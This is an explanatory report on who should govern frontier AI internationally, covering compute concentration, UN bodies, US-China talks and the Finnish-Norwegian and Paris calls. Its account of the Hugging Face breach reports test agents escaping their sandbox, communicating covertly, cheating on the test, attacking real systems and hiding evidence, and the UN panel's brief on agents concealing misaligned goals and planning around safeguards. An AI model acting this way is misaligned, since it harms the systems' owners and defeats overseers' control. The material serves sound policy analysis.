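# Who should govern advanced AI internationally: all states, the great powers or the frontier labs

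## Who builds advanced AI and what governing it internationally would involve

Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these systems, while billions of people elsewhere use AI or live with its effects. No worldwide body can license, inspect or penalise these companies. Governments, researchers and the companies disagree about who should set and enforce international rules. Some want institutions open to every state, some want an agreement or bloc led by the great powers, and some want a coalition of the remaining states. Others would leave most of this work to the companies.

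### The builders and their machines

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training, in which an automatic procedure runs through huge amounts of text, images or code and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its output. A frontier model is one at or near the limit of what any such system can do, and the companies that develop them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. That limit moves quickly. Ho and colleagues (2023) observed in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that the frontier models of a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. This makes the term "frontier" awkward to use in law, because a rule written around today's best system may soon cover ordinary products.

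Few countries produce leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 50 of the notable models released in 2025 to the United States, 30 to China, 5 to South Korea, and one each to France, Canada, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Companies working alone produced 87 of the year's 95 notable models, and universities working alone produced one. OpenAI (19), Google (12) and the Chinese company Alibaba (11) released the most. The research institute Epoch AI curates the underlying list by hand and includes models for their historical significance or citations as well as their performance. "Notable" is therefore a looser category than "frontier", and the group at the frontier is probably smaller than these counts suggest.

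Control of the hardware is even more concentrated. Training and running a model takes compute, which is processing work measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Frontier models need so much of it that only large data centres full of specialised chips can supply it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips that China makes for itself. Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all leading AI chips.

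This hardware is also what makes the builders visible. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why governments can get a grip on compute more easily than on data, algorithms or finished models:

- Large-scale training often needs thousands of chips in one cluster and a great deal of electricity, which is hard to hide.
- A seller can withhold a physical chip, whereas a file is easy to copy.
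- Officials can measure and report processing power as a number.
- A few firms dominate the main steps of chip production, so there are few places to watch.

A Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows some of what outsiders can learn about a site. Epoch AI's researchers measured and counted its cooling units in satellite images, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and inferred the site's electrical power from that. They then estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales and checked the result against the local substation and the backup generators, as Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the total at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses a chip's speed as a multiple of one Nvidia H100's. That is about 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

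The method is rough. Fan speed alone can change a capacity estimate by a factor of two, according to Jacobs in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center boom*. A building's size also doesn't show who is using it, because most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes about its own data. Smuggling adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI thinks that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two independent estimates of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents for the whole country. ChinaTalk still considers a tight range unknowable, because outsiders cannot see how many chips Chinese firms smuggle in or rent remotely abroad.

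Governments can find out roughly where large-scale AI work could happen, but it is harder to find out what goes on inside those sites, and the companies have been disclosing less about it. By Stanford HAI's count, the developers of 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 did not release their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the parameter counts or training data sizes of several of their most resource-intensive models.

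### Why one country's AI reaches others

In July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by operating software on their own) escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs one of the largest platforms for sharing AI models and tools. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found an illicit way to communicate and formed teams to cheat on the test. Some 700 joined the attack, according to *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), which is by one of the outside investigators and also gives the 1,200 figure. The agents also tried to hide or erase the evidence (Hindustan Times, *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Hugging Face took three days to notice the intruders and afterwards rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure,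 according to Newsbeast's *Αδέξιο και πρόχειρο, αλλά ασταμάτητο*, a Greek account of what the company told security professionals.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to announce the attack, on 16 July. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that the attack had come from its own test. It then chose two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved, and they published their findings on 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the inquiry to the events of 7 to 13 July.

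The breach is an imperfect example of harm across borders, since both companies have their headquarters in the United States. But the agents reached their target over the internet, and their method did not depend on where the target was. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to the US government-funded broadcaster VOA. In that case the developer and the victim were in different countries, and the Australian government has little say over how an American company builds and tests its agents.

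The case for international rules rests partly on accidents of this kind and partly on deliberate misuse. Ho and colleagues point to models that can help to design dangerous chemicals or write malicious software, which an attacker in one country can use against people in any other. They argue that national regulation may fail even inside the country that adopts it, because its residents can use foreign products and be harmed by accidents abroad. Competition makes this worse, because a government that expects AI to bring economic and military advantage has a reason to regulate its own companies lightly. The number of possible sources of harm also tends to grow. Estimates from around 2023 had the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falling about tenfold every two years, and open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run and modify, follow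 the leading models after some delay.

The benefits spread less easily. Many societies cannot afford to develop advanced systems, and the companies that do may neglect their languages and needs or charge more than they can pay. Conflicting national rules can also discourage developers from offering their products in some countries. Poorer states may therefore want different things from an international arrangement than the United States or China do, starting with access. But access alone may not help them much. Ho and colleagues warn that the deeper obstacles are education, infrastructure and the lack of local firms that could use the technology, and they doubt whether an AI access programme would be a better use of development money than the alternatives.

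### What an international arrangement could do

Governing AI involves several separate jobs. Ho and colleagues list eight, four concerned with research and the spread of technology and four with making and enforcing rules. Most of the debate is about a few of these, each of which has a precedent in another field.

The model for building scientific consensus on AI is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Member states nominate the experts, and state representatives review the key documents line by line with the scientists before approving them. An AI counterpart would try to establish what the systems can do and which risks deserve action before the harm occurs. It would start from a weaker position, with more room for politics, because research on advanced AI's risks was thin in 2023. By comparison, 234 scientists from 66 states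 drew on 14,000 papers for one recent IPCC assessment. The United Nations General Assembly nevertheless established a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*).

**Setting standards.** The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards for civil aviation, which national authorities then apply. A similar body for AI could save regulators from each devising their own safety rules and developers from having to meet dozens of incompatible ones. But international standard-setting is slow, and by the time states agree on how to handle one generation of models, the labs may have released the next.

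**Supporting access.** Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, pays for innovation and negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies so that low-income countries can vaccinate their populations. A similar partnership could buy or commission AI services for countries that the market serves badly. Vaccines are hard to turn into weapons, but a general-purpose model that can help defend infrastructure may also help attackers. The partnership would therefore have to spread the benefits without letting the model itself leak.

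**Monitoring.** The usual comparison is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. This is among the more intrusive forms of international monitoring. Under the Paris climate agreement, states report on themselves. ICAO goes further by examining whether governments have adopted the right rules and, in some cases, whether they enforce them. An AI regime modelled on the IAEA might detect and inspect large data centres. More intrusive monitoring is harder to get states to agree to, and a state may fear that inspectors will pass its secrets to an adversary.

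**Enforcing.** International organisations rarely have the power to punish a state, so enforcement usually means that the other members exclude it. In aviation, for example, states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions that lack ICAO certification. Ho and colleagues suggest that states could likewise refuse AI imports from countries without certification, or make access to chips and cloud computing conditional on taking part. Restricting chips and cloud computing would put pressure on states only while a few countries control the supply.

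The rest of their list includes control of inputs and joint safety research, perhaps in a shared laboratory like the particle physics centre CERN. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands already control inputs by restricting sales of some chips and chip-making equipment to China.

In Ho and colleagues' scheme, the functions needed depend on the aim. Spreading beneficial technology requires scientific consensus and access but no monitoring, while restraining a contest between states requires monitoring and control of inputs first. The aim therefore also affects who has to take part. Ho and colleagues think broad membership matters where the goal is lasting consensus, but that a smaller group of states with frontier companies may have to deal with urgent risks first. They also see a drawback to starting small, because a club that has already written its rules may find it harder to recruit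 other countries later.

### The competing approaches

The main proposals differ on who should do these jobs. The table gives each in its usual form. Middle powers are states that lack the leading AI companies but have some leverage through their market, supply chain, expertise or diplomacy.

| Approach | Who decides | Whom the rules bind | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
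| Inclusive, usually through the United Nations | All states that wish to take part | States that accept the rules, and companies through national law | An international body, if states create one | Diplomatic pressure, or exclusion if enough members act together |
| Coalition of middle powers | The member governments | The members, and companies that want to operate in their markets | The members' regulators, separately or jointly | Fines or loss of market access |
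| Great-power | The United States and China together, or one of them at the head of a bloc | The two powers and their companies, or the members of the bloc | Each power watches the other, or the leading state watches the bloc | Retaliation, the end of the deal, or loss of access to chips and models |
| Self-governance by the labs | Each company's managers and board | The company itself | Its own staff and the outsiders it invites | Damage to its reputation, but no legal penalty under the policy itself |

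The outside review of the Hugging Face breach is an example of the approach in the last row of the table. The United Nations so far has bodies for assessing evidence and for discussion. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to keep talking and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Both arrangements fall far short of the inspections and penalties in the table.

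The US side calls those talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", where "super intelligence", or SI, usually means AI in general. VOA likewise calls Hugging Face an "SI platform", although the site mostly serves developers who share ordinary models and tools. The term can mislead because researchers generally reserve "superintelligence", written as one word, for AI far beyond human ability. An American announcement about "SI safety" may concern systems already on sale.

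The four approaches can also work together. Nighat Dad, who has advised the United Nations on AI, told Stokel-Walker that only a few companies and their home governments are in a position to slow AI development, and she saw the UN's task as protecting everyone else's interests. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, would have national governments, regional bodies and industry handle whatever they can handle effectively, while the UN would take on problems that spill over, for example by tracking AI incidents. Sometimes one level cannot function without another. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before Washington and Beijing can warn each other about an incident, each needs a domestic system that requires its companies to report one.

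## Governance through the United Nations, with every state included

### The case for giving every state a say

Supporters of including every state appeal first to fairness, because most people affected by advanced AI have no vote over the labs or the governments that regulate them. The UN warned in a 2024 press release, quoted by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), that the effects of AI "risk being imposed on most people without their having any say". UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters in July 2026 that the more AI advances without shared rules, "the less say governments and people will have", according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

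They conclude from this that rules made by a few states lack legitimacy. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports the UN's complaint that countries with advanced AI sectors have shaped most of the existing rules, while the countries most exposed to AI's consequences have had the least say in them. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told a conference in Geneva that AI is too consequential for a few to shape (Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026)).

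The figures behind the complaint come from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts that Guterres convened in 2023. The group counted which governments had endorsed each of seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN. Seven countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) had endorsed all seven, and 118 of the UN's 193 member states had endorsed none. Those 118 include 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group, 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group and 25 of the 33 in its Latin American and Caribbean group. Every state in the Western European and Others group had endorsed at least one.

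The first of these numbers is less striking than it looks, because one of the seven initiatives was a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, so no more than seven countries could have joined them all. The sample also leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, which were open to far more states. The second number is more meaningful, because a government could avoid being counted in it by endorsing just one of the seven initiatives, and about three-fifths of the world's governments had endorsed none.

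The Advisory Body also argues that rules work less well when some countries are excluded. Developers can look for the place with the weakest standards, and an incident that begins in one jurisdiction may do its damage in another where nobody has agreed to help. States that had no part in writing a rule also have less reason to keep it. The experts compare possible "red lines" for AI to the ban on human cloning and think they would be enforceable only if the whole world accepted them and somebody monitored compliance.

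They concede in the same passage that while the cost of building any given AI system falls over time, the cost of building the most advanced one keeps rising, and that the most advanced systems are arguably the ones that most need control. A country that can't afford to train a frontier model can't break a rule about training one, but it can still host a data centre, resell chips or run an open-weight model, and in a few years it may be able to build what only the leaders can build today. So the practical argument for including every state is stronger for rules about how AI spreads and is used than for rules about frontier training. The fairness argument applies to both kinds of rule, regardless of cost.

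### The bodies that the UN has created

All 193 UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared principles and commitments on digital technology, in September 2024. In it, they agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on AI governance. They settled the details on 26 August 2025, when the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote. The resolution sets out who sits on the two bodies and what they do. It limits both to civilian AI, although, as Guterres has pointed out, armies use the same models and chips.

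| | Global Digital Compact | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Set common aims for digital technology | Assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Discuss cooperation and share experience |
| Membership | All 193 UN member states | 40 experts, each serving three years in a personal capacity | All governments, with companies, researchers and civil society |
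| Decision rule | Agreement in the General Assembly | None in the resolution; the Panel looks for broad scientific consensus | No votes; two co-chairs write a summary |
| Output | Political commitments, due for review at the Assembly session that opens in September 2027 | One report a year, plus short briefs | The co-chairs' summary |
| What it cannot do | Bind a state or a company | Prescribe policy or demand information from a lab | Adopt rules or penalise anyone |

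The rules for choosing the Panel keep any one country from dominating it. The Secretary-General runs an open call and proposes 40 names, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, so Americans and Chinese together can hold at most four seats. UN staff may not serve, and members must disclose conflicts of interest throughout their term. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

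Unlike the IPCC, the Panel does not need the UN or its member states to approve its findings, so no government can weaken the wording. But ministers can also ignore the findings more easily than if their own delegations had approved them. Ressa told reporters that the Panel still required broad scientific agreement before including a finding in its preliminary report of July 2026.

The Panel still worked quickly despite that bar, releasing a brief on the Hugging Face breach on 21 September 2026, less than four weeks after METR published its investigation. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Thematic Brief on AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* treats the breach as one of the clearest real-world warnings so far that capable agents may pursue goals that conflict with what people intended ("misalignment"). It traces the agents' misconduct back to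 May, well before the breach, and notes that no human directed the individual steps.

In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release accompanying the brief, Bengio said the breach combined three conditions: the agents had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that let them. The Panel offers two readings. The milder is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity and safeguards are improving more slowly than the models. The more serious is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. If that is right, tighter security will not be enough, because a more capable agent could understand the safeguards and plan around them. The Panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is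 or when it might happen.

The brief's most relevant finding on who should govern AI is that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. This is a practical reason to pool reports internationally, regardless of one's views on fairness. The Panel cannot act on the finding because its mandate is to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the brief reviews how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle risk and leaves governments to choose. The Panel also could not investigate for itself, and relied on what OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed, METR's inquiry and other research. Since OpenAI had limited METR to one week in July, most of what the Panel knows about May and June presumably comes from the companies.

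Governments are supposed to take up such findings at the Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Stokel-Walker reports that delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 people attended. One of the co-chairs, Estonia's UN ambassador Rein Tammsaar, put attendance at 170 countries and more than 4,000 people, as Donmez reported in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (2026). Even the lower count is over four-fifths of the UN's membership, so the meeting included many of the governments that had endorsed none of the Advisory Body's seven initiatives.

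Bringing them in changed the agenda. Organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting, and IT-Online reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, infrastructure and access to computing. Most other groups put safety first. A universal forum may therefore focus less on loss of control than some lab executives and safety researchers hope, because many of the governments there want to discuss getting AI before restraining it.

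The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They wrote it on their own authority, so no state has to agree with it. The co-chairs of the next meeting, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, have the harder task of consulting governments to reach "common understandings" on priority areas, which will then inform the review of the Compact.

This arrangement is more modest than the one the Advisory Body recommended. The Advisory Body wanted a new AI office in the UN secretariat and two meetings a year, at which governments could also voluntarily report serious AI incidents. The General Assembly provided for one meeting of up to two days, did not list incident reporting among its topics, and told the secretariat to support both bodies from existing resources. Help with travel for delegates from developing countries depends on donations. But the Advisory Body did not ask for inspectors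 or penalties either. It concluded from its consultations that such powers would first need a treaty, and that nobody had yet made the case for one.

### Guterres's proposals and the Security Council briefing

Guterres went further when he opened the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026. He called for "responsible pacing" of AI development, the South African news site ITWeb reports, meaning that AI should not advance faster than society can manage it. He also called for a multilateral AI risk management framework with independent oversight. He wanted the countries with the most capable AI to tell each other about new safety risks, cooperate on testing and work towards common safeguards, and he compared this to the arrangements Cold War rivals used to reduce the danger of nuclear war.

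Guterres didn't settle who would do the overseeing or how anyone would decide that development was going too fast. An independent overseer with access to the labs would also go well beyond the mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue, so governments would have to agree to create one. In the same debate, US President Donald Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", which is hard to reconcile with an agreed pace. Guterres is stepping down after a decade, so he will not be in office to pursue the idea. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, regard the choice of his successor as critical for the UN's work on AI. They admire that work, and their organisation contributed to it by sending the Advisory Body a plan that included an international AI panel.

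The Security Council held a ministerial briefing on the risks of frontier AI on 23 September, convened by France, which held the presidency that month. Unlike the General Assembly, the Council has only fifteen members, five of which hold a veto, but it can impose obligations on every state. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the briefing was the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject falls within the Council's responsibility for international peace and security because AI gives more people access to expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry that they could use to attack others.

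The Council heard from Bengio and from chief executives of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI. A former chief of staff at the OECD objects in IPS Journal that, apart from member states' representatives, Bengio was the only speaker from outside the industry, and the Council heard no women and nobody from civil society or the developing world. She notes that the Council could have partly fixed this by inviting Ressa.

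It makes sense to call the people who build frontier systems to discuss how those systems fail. But the General Assembly had deliberately given the Panel one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and the Council heard only the first. The meeting also did not cover AI's effects on jobs and inequality. The Council's mandate is peace and security, and several of its members did not want to intrude on the work of other UN agencies.

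### China's multilateral offer

The United States and China took opposite positions at that meeting. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international discussion of AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China presents itself as the great power that wants governance open to all. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Chinese officials said they were considering Shanghai for its headquarters. A year earlier China had led the General Assembly's resolution on AI capacity-building, a little over three months after an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI.

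The offer meets a real demand, because governments ranked capacity-building first before the Geneva dialogue. It also brings China influence, most visibly in technical work at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology. Stokel-Walker reported in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026) that the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads an effort there to turn an ITU standard for testing AI models into a working system for use worldwide. Whoever writes such tests has a large part in deciding which systems count as safe. Chinese experts also lead a new ITU group on AI in robots and other physical machines, which will next meet in Hangzhou.

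The coalition behind the new ITU groups includes the French and South Korean governments and the French company Thales, as well as Huawei and China Mobile, so the work is not a Chinese front. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs an ITU study group on security, says China is strong there because it plans, and partly because others haven't taken part. He complains that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is.

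The organisation proposed for Shanghai could have a hundred members and still serve mainly China, if China pays the staff and sets the agenda and the other members can't outvote it. A better test of inclusiveness than the number of members is whether the others could adopt a rule that Chinese labs would have to follow. The UN's own AI bodies can't bind Chinese or American labs either, but they have safeguards against capture, such as the limit of two Panel members per nationality and the pairing of co-chairs. The new organisation would need comparable safeguards to be inclusive in practice. It would also have to function without the United States, unless the US government dropped its objection to global governance.

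### Whether 193 states can act in time

The main weakness of the inclusive approach is the difficulty of reaching agreement. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, conceded in Geneva that the UN is "the sum of 193 member states" and that getting them to agree is "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, called binding global rules essentially unachievable in the present political climate. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) traces the problem to the UN's main asset, the participation of every state, which gives its decisions legitimacy but also pulls them towards the least that everyone will accept.

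Governments agreed to create the Panel and the Dialogue in September 2024. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to secure both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that the only scheduled chance to give them stronger powers comes in 2027 or 2028. That is at least three years after the original decision, and AI models fall behind the frontier within a year.

The UN's defenders have several answers, some stronger than others. They argue that some of the work needs no agreement among governments, and the Panel's quick brief on the Hugging Face breach supports this. They also argue that willing states can move first. Baerbock said that nobody had to wait for all 193 members before protecting children from AI, and France, Spain and UNICEF have formed a coalition to do that. Oweke adds that any member may bring a resolution to the General Assembly at any time. But such a coalition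 uses the UN as a meeting place and gives up the claim that everyone had a part in making the rules. The same applies to the call by Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries for an international agency to oversee frontier AI.

The IPS Journal article points out that governments can act quickly when they want to. They set up the International Energy Agency soon after the oil shocks of the 1970s and the Financial Action Task Force, which combats money laundering, in 1989. Both are awkward examples for the inclusive approach, because small groups of rich countries founded them and others joined or complied later. The article's broader example is the OECD's 2021 agreement on a minimum corporate tax, which it says unravelled once Trump withdrew the United States. In these cases, fast action was seldom combined with wide membership, and even the widest agreement depended on one large economy.

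A more basic criticism is that a single centre is the wrong goal. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* calls attempts to consolidate international AI governance premature and prefers the present mix of separate efforts, because the problems are too complex and too new for one institution. The Advisory Body also wanted a network and wrote that the UN need not perform every function. They disagree over whether the network needs one place where every state is present. The Advisory Body thinks that without one, the separate initiatives will develop into incompatible systems and leave most developing countries out.

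### Whether a seat brings any power

An interviewer asked Baerbock how the UN could offer developing countries more than "a performative seat at the table". The Panel's preliminary report contains evidence for that worry. According to The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*, the Panel found that most countries lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models or take a meaningful part in governing them. They depend on systems they can't build, inspect or fully adapt. A delegate from such a country may speak at the Dialogue, but has little to bargain with and no independent way to check a company's claims.

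The Panel can narrow this gap in knowledge by giving small states the same assessment as large ones. A seat also lets governments raise subjects that the smaller clubs neglect, which the Advisory Body says include access to computing power and the governance of training data. Guterres has also announced a Global Fund for AI, which would help only if it receives contributions. These modest gains help states argue their case but give them no power over the companies.

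The United States is among the states that do have such a hold, and its opposition is the most serious obstacle. Kratsios told the Security Council that "you cannot govern a technology you do not understand". This is a fair reason to be wary of writing detailed rules too early, but it is a weaker objection to the Panel, whose purpose is to improve that understanding. The United States has sometimes engaged with the UN on AI. It brought the first AI resolution to the General Assembly and allowed resolution 79/325 to pass without a vote in 2025. But a discussion forum places few demands on Washington, so letting one through doesn't show whether it would accept inspectors. Oweke thinks any UN role beyond convening discussions depends on persuading the US government and its allies to value the institution, which he calls "an extremely uphill task".

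He sees one opportunity in the labs. Their leaders have called on governments to act together on AI safety, but in his view they have not taken part meaningfully in UN discussions of it. If they did, they could share expertise that most governments lack, and they might also gain considerable influence over the rules that bind them.

The AI for Good Global Commission shows how that can go wrong. The ITU launched it in Geneva in July 2026 with Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce. Its more than 40 members include heads of state, UN leaders and figures from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company ZTE. It has no members from the US or Chinese governments, civil society organisations or academia. An open letter to the ITU's head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, protested that states and companies should not shape AI governance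 alone. One signatory, Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, argues that groups working with vulnerable people are usually the first to hear when a technology harms those people.

The Commission can be defended on the grounds that it makes no rules and needs companies that can invest if it is to widen access to AI, build trust and narrow the digital divide. Civil society also had a place at the Global Dialogue the same week. But a body meant to build trust has little reason to leave out the people most likely to report that trust is misplaced, and including a few of them would not have kept the companies from investing. The record of its model, the Broadband Commission of 2010, is also a reason for modest expectations. After 15 years of that commission's advocacy, 2.2 billion people, a quarter of the world's population, are still offline, though nobody knows how many would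 be offline without it.

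## Coalitions without the United States and China

Several governments have started writing common rules with willing partners instead of waiting for agreement among all 193 UN members or between the United States and China. They leave the texts open for others to sign later. Meanwhile, they share expertise on testing models and count on the labs wanting access to their markets. A company that must meet a safety standard to sell in a large group of countries may find it cheaper to meet it everywhere than to maintain two versions of its product. Once it does, its own government has less reason to oppose the standard. Legal scholars call this the "Brussels effect", after the EU rules on chemicals and data privacy that many foreign companies follow worldwide.

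The plan could fail because the willing states have too little that the labs or the great powers want, or because they are afraid to use what they have as leverage. Coalitions of this kind issued two joint texts in autumn 2026, and neither sets a penalty.

### The Finnish-Norwegian call

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September 2026, two days before the Security Council briefing. They pointed to recent cases in which AI systems had got round the safeguards on their tests and broken into real systems. They named no company, but the description fits the Hugging Face breach. The text, on the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests, each to a different audience:

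1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and evaluations they trust.
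3. UN member states should build on existing bodies and explore creating an international institution. It would set standards, make verification possible, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, meaning measured levels of ability at which an agreed duty begins.

The proposed institution is the most ambitious part, because neither of the UN's new AI bodies can set a standard or check compliance. But the signatories only ask states to "explore" it, and they don't say where the thresholds should lie, who would measure them, or what governments would do once they had convened. The governments also ask companies to adopt mandatory testing instead of promising to legislate, but testing is mandatory only if some authority can act against a company that skips it.

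The launch signatories came from Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, also signed. A head of state or government signed for most of the 20 states, while foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the Emirates. More countries have joined since.

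### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron involved companies in the next call. He had discussed AI with their executives at the G7 summit in Évian in June. SecurityWeek reported that Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, said afterwards that the consensus was "we need something". On 9 November about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers met in Paris and by video and agreed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. In the Élysée's copy, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories concede that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, and they name the Finnish-Norwegian call among the efforts they are building on.

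According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the French presidency presented the Paris Call as the first declaration to gather companies' commitments to a coordinated international response. This somewhat overstates its novelty, since the declaration cites the safety commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024. The Paris Call is distinctive because governments and companies signed the same document and each took on duties in it.

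The full text is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Developers of frontier models promise to:

- disclose what their models can do, where they fall short and what risks are known;
- support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators;
- build mechanisms that can shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use;
- set up internal governance with defined responsibilities, adequate resources and independent oversight.

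They also acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", in which someone alters an open-weight model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but they make no specific promise about it. A shutdown mechanism would not help, because the developer doesn't control the copies other people run.

The promise on shutdown is the most obviously relevant to recent events. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an OpenAI test, so a rule that covered only released products would not have applied to them. The promise on evaluation is much looser. Developers will support evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". OpenAI could have agreed to this wording and still limited METR's inquiry to one week.

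Governments commit to secure, confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. They also recognise that the law should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Companies benefit too, because the stated aims include giving them legal certainty. The whistleblower channels are the easiest promise to check, because it will be clear in a year whether each government has set one up.

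Policymakers, researchers and developers will also work together on a common framework for evaluating frontier models, drawing on the existing international network of evaluation institutes. They will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format in a public repository. They will also try to agree on how to classify serious incidents and to warn one another early. The text Macron got the companies to sign asks less of states than the September one. Its signatories are more cautious about a permanent body. They see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but do not mention verification by an international institution or capability thresholds.

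Published lists of the signatories conflict. The table separates the names that appear on every list from the rest.

| Position on the Paris Call | States | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Signed, according to every list | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia |
| Signed, according to some lists | Japan, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom | Sakana AI |
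| Did not sign | The United States, China | Google, Meta |

The count of six states comes from the Élysée, according to *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX. The next day the Dutch government listed nine, which were France and the eight countries whose leaders took part in the meeting. Someone may have copied the attendance list, or Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom may have added their names afterwards, because the Call stayed open. But Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, still counted six on the evening after the Dutch list appeared, so six is the safer figure. Stanciuc also counts Sakana AI, a Japanese developer missing from the Dutch list.

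US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, although his government did not sign. The French presidency mentioned no Chinese official among the attendees.

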